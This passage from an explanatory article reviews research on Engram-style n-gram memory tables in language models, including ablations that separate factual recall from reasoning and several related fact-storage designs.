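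The gains in recall may be small because Engram-27B's memory takes the place of some experts. Jelassi and colleagues found that extra experts mainly help models memorize, so the change partly replaces one kind of storage with another. Engram-40B is a better test because it adds memory to Engram-27B without removing experts. The extra memory raised TriviaQA by 1.1 points and PopQA by 1.8, but it also raised BBH by 1.6 and GSM8K by 2.0. HumanEval fell by 2.4, and Cheng and colleagues suspect the larger model needed more training.

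### Switching the memory off

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the memory of a trained model. Its scores on factual tests fell to between 29% (TriviaQA) and 44% of their original values, while its scores on reading comprehension tests stayed at 81–93%. The researchers focused on these two kinds of test, which were affected most and least, because the model had not been trained to work without its memory and switching it off could make results on mixed tasks hard to interpret. But reading comprehension is not the same as reasoning, because the passage often contains the answer.

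Later models allow a comparison with mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion backbone parameters and 196 billion in Engram tables. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion backbone parameters and 51 billion in a similar memory. In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) removed the memory tables from both models and from a third, LongCat-Flash-Lite. The table gives scores before and after removal.

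| Model | PopQA | Natural Questions | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.2 → 20.9 | 43.2 → 30.4 | 96.4 → 95.8 | 97.6 → 90.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3 → 26.6 | 42.4 → 37.6 | 87.6 → 83.0 | 95.7 → 94.5 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 26.6 → 11.8 | 26.2 → 10.4 | 90.8 → 13.0 | 68.9 → 9.1 |

The DeepSeek model lost more than half of its PopQA score but only 0.6 points (three of 500 problems) on GSM8K. This is one of the clearest single dissociations between recall and a reasoning benchmark. Answer length can't explain it, because errors had more chances to build up in the mathematics answers, which could run to hundreds of tokens, than in the trivia answers, which were at most 16 tokens long. But GSM8K is very easy for this model, so moderate damage to its reasoning might not show in the score. The model also lost about 12 problems on HumanEval, which suggests that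 the memory is not only for facts.

The LongCat model lost almost all of its ability, with its MMLU score falling from 80.8% to 28.5%, close to guessing. It seems to depend on its tables for processing language in general, so a component that is separate in a diagram may not have a separate function.

Even in the DeepSeek model, the tables hold only part of the model's knowledge. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) set the tables to zero and tested recall with more questions and different prompts. The score on PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects, fell from 52.4% to 15.6%, but the score on TriviaQA fell only from 82.8% to 68.4%. The backbone probably stores many of the better-known facts.

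The gate values fit this explanation. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", one gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The model correctly answered Anthony Burgess with its normal tables but named Ellen Gilchrist when Chen and colleagues compressed them to about one bit per value. This compression lowered the score by 6.2 points on the quarter of PopQA questions with the least popular subjects and by 1.5 points on the quarter with the most popular. In the Qwen model, the score fell most on the quarter with the second-least popular subjects.

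A double dissociation would also require an ablation with the reverse effect. Removing the whole backbone would destroy both abilities, because the backbone processes the question and produces the answer. Researchers would have to find a more selective target within it, as they do in an ordinary model.

### Effective depth

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to what they call effective depth. If a lookup in layer 2 supplies "Princess of Wales", the layers that would have assembled the name can do something else, as if the model had more layers. As evidence, they translated each layer's residual stream into a prediction of the next token and found that the early layers' predictions were closer to the final one in the Engram models than in the model without memory. They also compared layers using centered kernel alignment, which measures whether two layers treat the same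 inputs as similar, and found that layer 5 of Engram-27B most resembled roughly layer 12 of the model without memory.

The second comparison used only the last tokens of names, where a lookup should help most. It doesn't show that the model gains seven layers for a mathematics problem, or that it uses any freed layers to reason. A separate experiment with a 12-layer model supports the idea that the lookup saves the model work in its early layers. A single memory module worked best in layer 2, where it reduced the loss from 1.808 to 1.770, and it helped less in deeper layers.

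Tests with long prompts provide better evidence that memory can help reasoning without supplying the relevant facts. In one test, a model has to follow a chain of variable assignments through a long text. The assignments are new in each prompt, so the table can't have stored them. Among models that predicted text equally well before long-context training, accuracy was 87.2% with Engram and 77.0% without it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the lookup handles short phrases and leaves attention free to connect distant parts of the text.

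Other results are less favorable. In *FactorEngram*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained their own copies of Engram on small models. Average accuracy on seven tests, mostly of common sense and simple science, rose from 48.1% to 49.1% with a backbone of 340 million parameters, but only from 55.6% to 55.8% with one of 1 billion. Their own version of the memory also worked well in the middle layers, which fits poorly with the idea that the benefit comes from sparing the early layers work. Qwen's developers found that larger tables kept improving the model's predictions of text while its benchmark accuracy leveled off.

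Engram's lookup is also limited to words that appear in the text, which matters for latent reasoning. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas", it can retrieve information stored under "Dallas" but can't look up "Texas" unless the model writes that word as an intermediate step. *Lngram* (2026) presents a variant that computes its addresses from the model's internal state instead of the text, so it could in principle look up "Texas" even if the model hasn't written it.

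### When memory helps scientific reasoning

In *Memory Is Not Always Needed*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added an Engram-style memory to two existing models and tested them on laboratory procedures and chemistry. The table gives accuracy before and after they added the memory, measured by exact match for the ordering task.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a procedure | 46% → 53% | 60% → 60% |
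| Put its steps in order | 22% → 22% | 39% → 43% |
| Find errors in it | 56% → 56% | 60% → 61% |
| Understand the structure of molecules | 63% → 56% | 52% → 53% |

The older model improved on questions about a procedure, while the newer one improved on ordering its steps, which depends more on inference. Neither result shows a general benefit for knowledge or for reasoning. The memory worked best in late layers for finding errors and in middle layers for answering questions, but ordering worked best without it.

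The researchers also grouped questions by how the original model had handled them. When they grouped questions by how consistent the model's answers were, memory raised accuracy by about 2 points in biology and lowered it by about 4 in chemistry. The gain was 4.7 points on chemistry questions where the original model's reasoning had been faulty. Part of that gain could be regression to the mean, because the researchers had selected questions on which the model had gone wrong.

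Bi and colleagues conclude that models should use memory selectively, and they built a router that switches it on for some questions. In the comparisons they show, the router did better than switching memory on at random equally often. Their results apply less to models like Engram-27B, which learn with a memory from the start. A model that learned its facts before the memory was added may gain little from it, and the added vectors can interfere with reasoning that already worked.

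### Other ways to move facts out of the main weights

Memory layers also keep a large table of trainable vectors, but the model finds entries by comparing its internal state with learned keys. This lookup is closer than Engram's fixed hashing to the key–value account of ordinary MLP layers. Apple's hierarchical memories add a small block of parameters, chosen from a memory bank to suit the context, to a small language model. This is meant to keep rare knowledge in the bank and common knowledge in the model itself.

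Limited-memory language models learn to look up facts in an external database. During training, the developers leave the retrieved values out of the loss, so the model is under little pressure to memorize them. This comes closer to completely separating fact storage from the rest of the model, though the model must still select what to look up and work out how to use the result.

Some researchers add facts to an Engram table after training. In *EngramEdit* (2026), the edited model favored the new answer on 5,850 prompts. Disabling the updates related to each fact reversed that preference on 5,228 of them, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen updates reversed none. This shows that the model reads the new facts from the table, but it doesn't show where the model stored the original ones.

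Li used the same idea for personal assistants, storing the facts about each user in table rows and the skill of reasoning with them in a single adapter shared by all users. On average, this design answered indirect questions correctly 5.6 times as often as a separate LoRA adapter for each user. Writing the facts as rows also left the model's predictions on unrelated text almost unchanged. Separate components can therefore hold facts and the skill of reasoning with them, at least when the facts are short and personal.

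### Separable by design

Removing the memory from the DeepSeek model harms its recall far more than its school mathematics, yet training Engram with a larger memory raised scores on both recall and reasoning. These results are compatible because a memory changes what the rest of the model learns during training. If many models had memories of different sizes, their knowledge and reasoning scores would tend to rise together. Factor analysis might then find only a general factor, as in the made-up population with fully separate parts.

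Engram shows that a transformer can keep many of its facts in a separate table. But engineers built in that separation, so it doesn't show that ordinary models have one. Those models may have learned to store facts differently.

Engram models could still help researchers study ordinary ones, because the location of their memory is known and researchers can test whether other methods find it. Researchers could apply the importance scores that Kim and colleagues used, or the curvature ranking of Merullo and colleagues, to the whole DeepSeek model. A method that works should select many rows of the memory table for obscure trivia and few for logic puzzles. If a method missed this deliberately built store, its failure to find one in an ordinary model would be weak evidence that none exists.
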